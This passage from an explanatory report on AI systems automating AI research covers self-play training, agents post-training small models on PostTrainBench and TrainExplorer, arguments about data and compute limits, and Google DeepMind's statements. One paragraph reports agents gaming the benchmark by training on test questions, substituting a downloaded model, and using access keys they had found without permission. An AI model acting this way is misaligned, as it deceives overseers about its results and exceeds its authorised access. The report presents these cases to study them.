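1. The model writes a short program and an input for it. It first sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.
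2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that fail or that give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model gets two of the three parts (program, input and output) and tries to work out the third. When the program is missing, the model gets several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description.
4. Python checks the answer, and training rewards the model for both setting the task and solving it.

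The reward for setting a task favours difficult but solvable ones. It is zero if the model always or never solves the task, and otherwise $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts in which the model solves it. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that was specialised in programming. Its average score in mathematics and programming rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparison model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it trained only on coding tasks. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

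These gains are measured from raw Qwen base models, so some of them probably reflect learning to answer questions in the expected way. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, while Alibaba's chat version scored 46.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained in a comparison run on human-written mathematics problems.

Learning to set good tasks contributed little here, although that ability would matter most for a loop. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model only to solve tasks, it scored 45.4%, 1.4 points lower than when it was also trained to set them. Most of the benefit seems to come from having many valid tasks to practise on. People still designed the types of task, the rewards and the checks, and a short program is far easier to check with Python than a research idea.

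*Absolute Zero* is therefore good evidence that a shortage of human-written problems need not stop RL in programming. It is weaker evidence that learning can continue indefinitely. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones continued. The experiment also covers only one training run per base model, not a series of successor models.

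### AI agents that post-train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on post-training, the work that people did for R1 and Magistral. An AI agent gets a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no training data or starter code, and has to choose a method, find data, write the software and run the training. The benchmark uses four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and seven tests. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training brought smaller gains.

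In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming score of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file and trained again. After nine hours and 20 minutes, Gemma's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

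*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results on the same tests for newer agents and for its own system. That system selects methods to try from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training at a time to identify which changes help.

| Who did the post-training | Overall | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
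| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 5.1% | 22.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 5.0% | 25.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 7.5% | 30.1% | 94.4% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 11.4% | 31.8% | 92.0% |
| The models' developers | 51.1% | 29.2% | 36.2% | 85.0% |

The fairest baseline is the base model with worked examples in its prompt, because without them base models often fail simply by answering in the wrong format. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored below this baseline, which involves no training. Opus 4.6 only matched the baseline on AIME. It scored higher overall, mostly because of function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted command for another program. The best result from November 2026 is about twice the baseline on AIME and closes 63% of the overall gap between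 the baseline and the developers' own versions.

This is rapid progress, but comparing the agent with the developers is not entirely fair to either side. The developers used thousands of GPU-hours, while the agent had ten. But they had to make one model that was good at everything, and the agent could make a separate specialist for each test, which helps explain why agents did best on function calling.

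Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on test questions, submitting a finished model downloaded from the internet, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An AI judge checked for contaminated data and model substitution, and offending runs got the untrained model's score. In a loop without people, undetected cheating could make a round look successful when the model had not improved.

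None of these agents improved a model as capable as itself. GLM-5.2 is much stronger than the small models it trained, so it could draw on knowledge and methods far beyond theirs. An agent trying to improve the best model would not have that advantage. *TrainExplorer* also depended heavily on published research. In a test on the smallest base model, removing the stage that used the library lowered the overall score from 37.8% to 32.5%. The results are better evidence that AI can apply known methods than that it can discover new ones.

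### Would a shortage of data stop the loop?

In a 2026 reply to objections about data, Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI systems match human AI researchers. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement, and skills learned through RL still transfer only to a limited extent. Companies might have to record researchers' screens or build training tasks for most parts of the job.

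Forethought expects two further problems after that point. First, companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations and building tasks from existing software, but once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or inventing harder tasks. Second, AI systems will invent research methods that no human has written about. Today's models understand current methods partly because they have seen millions of posts and programs that use them, and a single write-up of a new method would teach them much less.

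Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose one step would take four months and the next would take one. If a lack of data makes each step 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument holds only if the slowdown is about the same at every step. On an old base model, each round might leave fewer solutions to find and tasks that are harder to check, so the slowdown could grow until progress stopped accelerating. The reply is also more convincing for a loop that includes new pretraining runs. Forethought expects AI systems to invent much more efficient learning algorithms, perhaps with new architectures, and post-training alone can't give an old base model a fundamentally new architecture.

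Forethought takes a shortage of compute more seriously. Some algorithmic improvements only help in larger training runs, so progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve $r$, taking Davidson's median from 1.25 to about 0.63, and progress would slow down. Progress would still accelerate only if $r$ had started above 2. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

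### What Google DeepMind reported

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), a rare assessment from inside a leading company, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI had automated some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

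Google's executives were more enthusiastic. According to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Business Insider's reporting, co-founder Sergey Brin said that month that Google's models had begun to help build their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improvement for Gemini, wrote that requests for post-training resources were shifting from raw chips to quotas for using Argon. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug later models.

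The statements can all be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its previous rate. Its contribution may also have grown between October and late November. The October finding is the stronger evidence about speed because it rests on an assessment of the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement.

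Neither statement settles whether Google can do without new pretraining. Artificial Analysis counted four Gemini 4 models released in seven weeks ("Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon", November 2026), which is less time than a typical large pretraining run takes. The models could share a base, but Google could also have pretrained several bases in parallel.

### A fast loop or better tools

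In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a wider disagreement about the growing use of AI in research. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

One argument for a fast loop is that a round of post-training can be short. If AI systems can run many rounds in parallel, they may make up for weak judgement by trying far more ideas than people could. Programming is a large part of AI research and one of the easiest skills to train with automatic checks, and *Absolute Zero* suggests that people need not supply the programming tasks. On *PostTrainBench*, agents went from doing harm to closing most of the gap in little more than a year. The old base model would only have to support improvement until the AI systems could design a much better way to pretrain the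 next one.

Sceptics can accept all the benchmark gains and still doubt that they lead to further gains. The largest early gains came from expanding a kind of training that had used little compute, which companies can do only once. People chose the methods in every documented round, and the agents' best results came from applying published research to small models. As long as even a few parts of the job need people, those parts limit the speed of the whole process. Google's October report fits this account well, since AI was already writing most of the code but overall progress had not significantly accelerated. Supporters of the fast loop can answer that they would also expect this until AI takes over the last of those parts.
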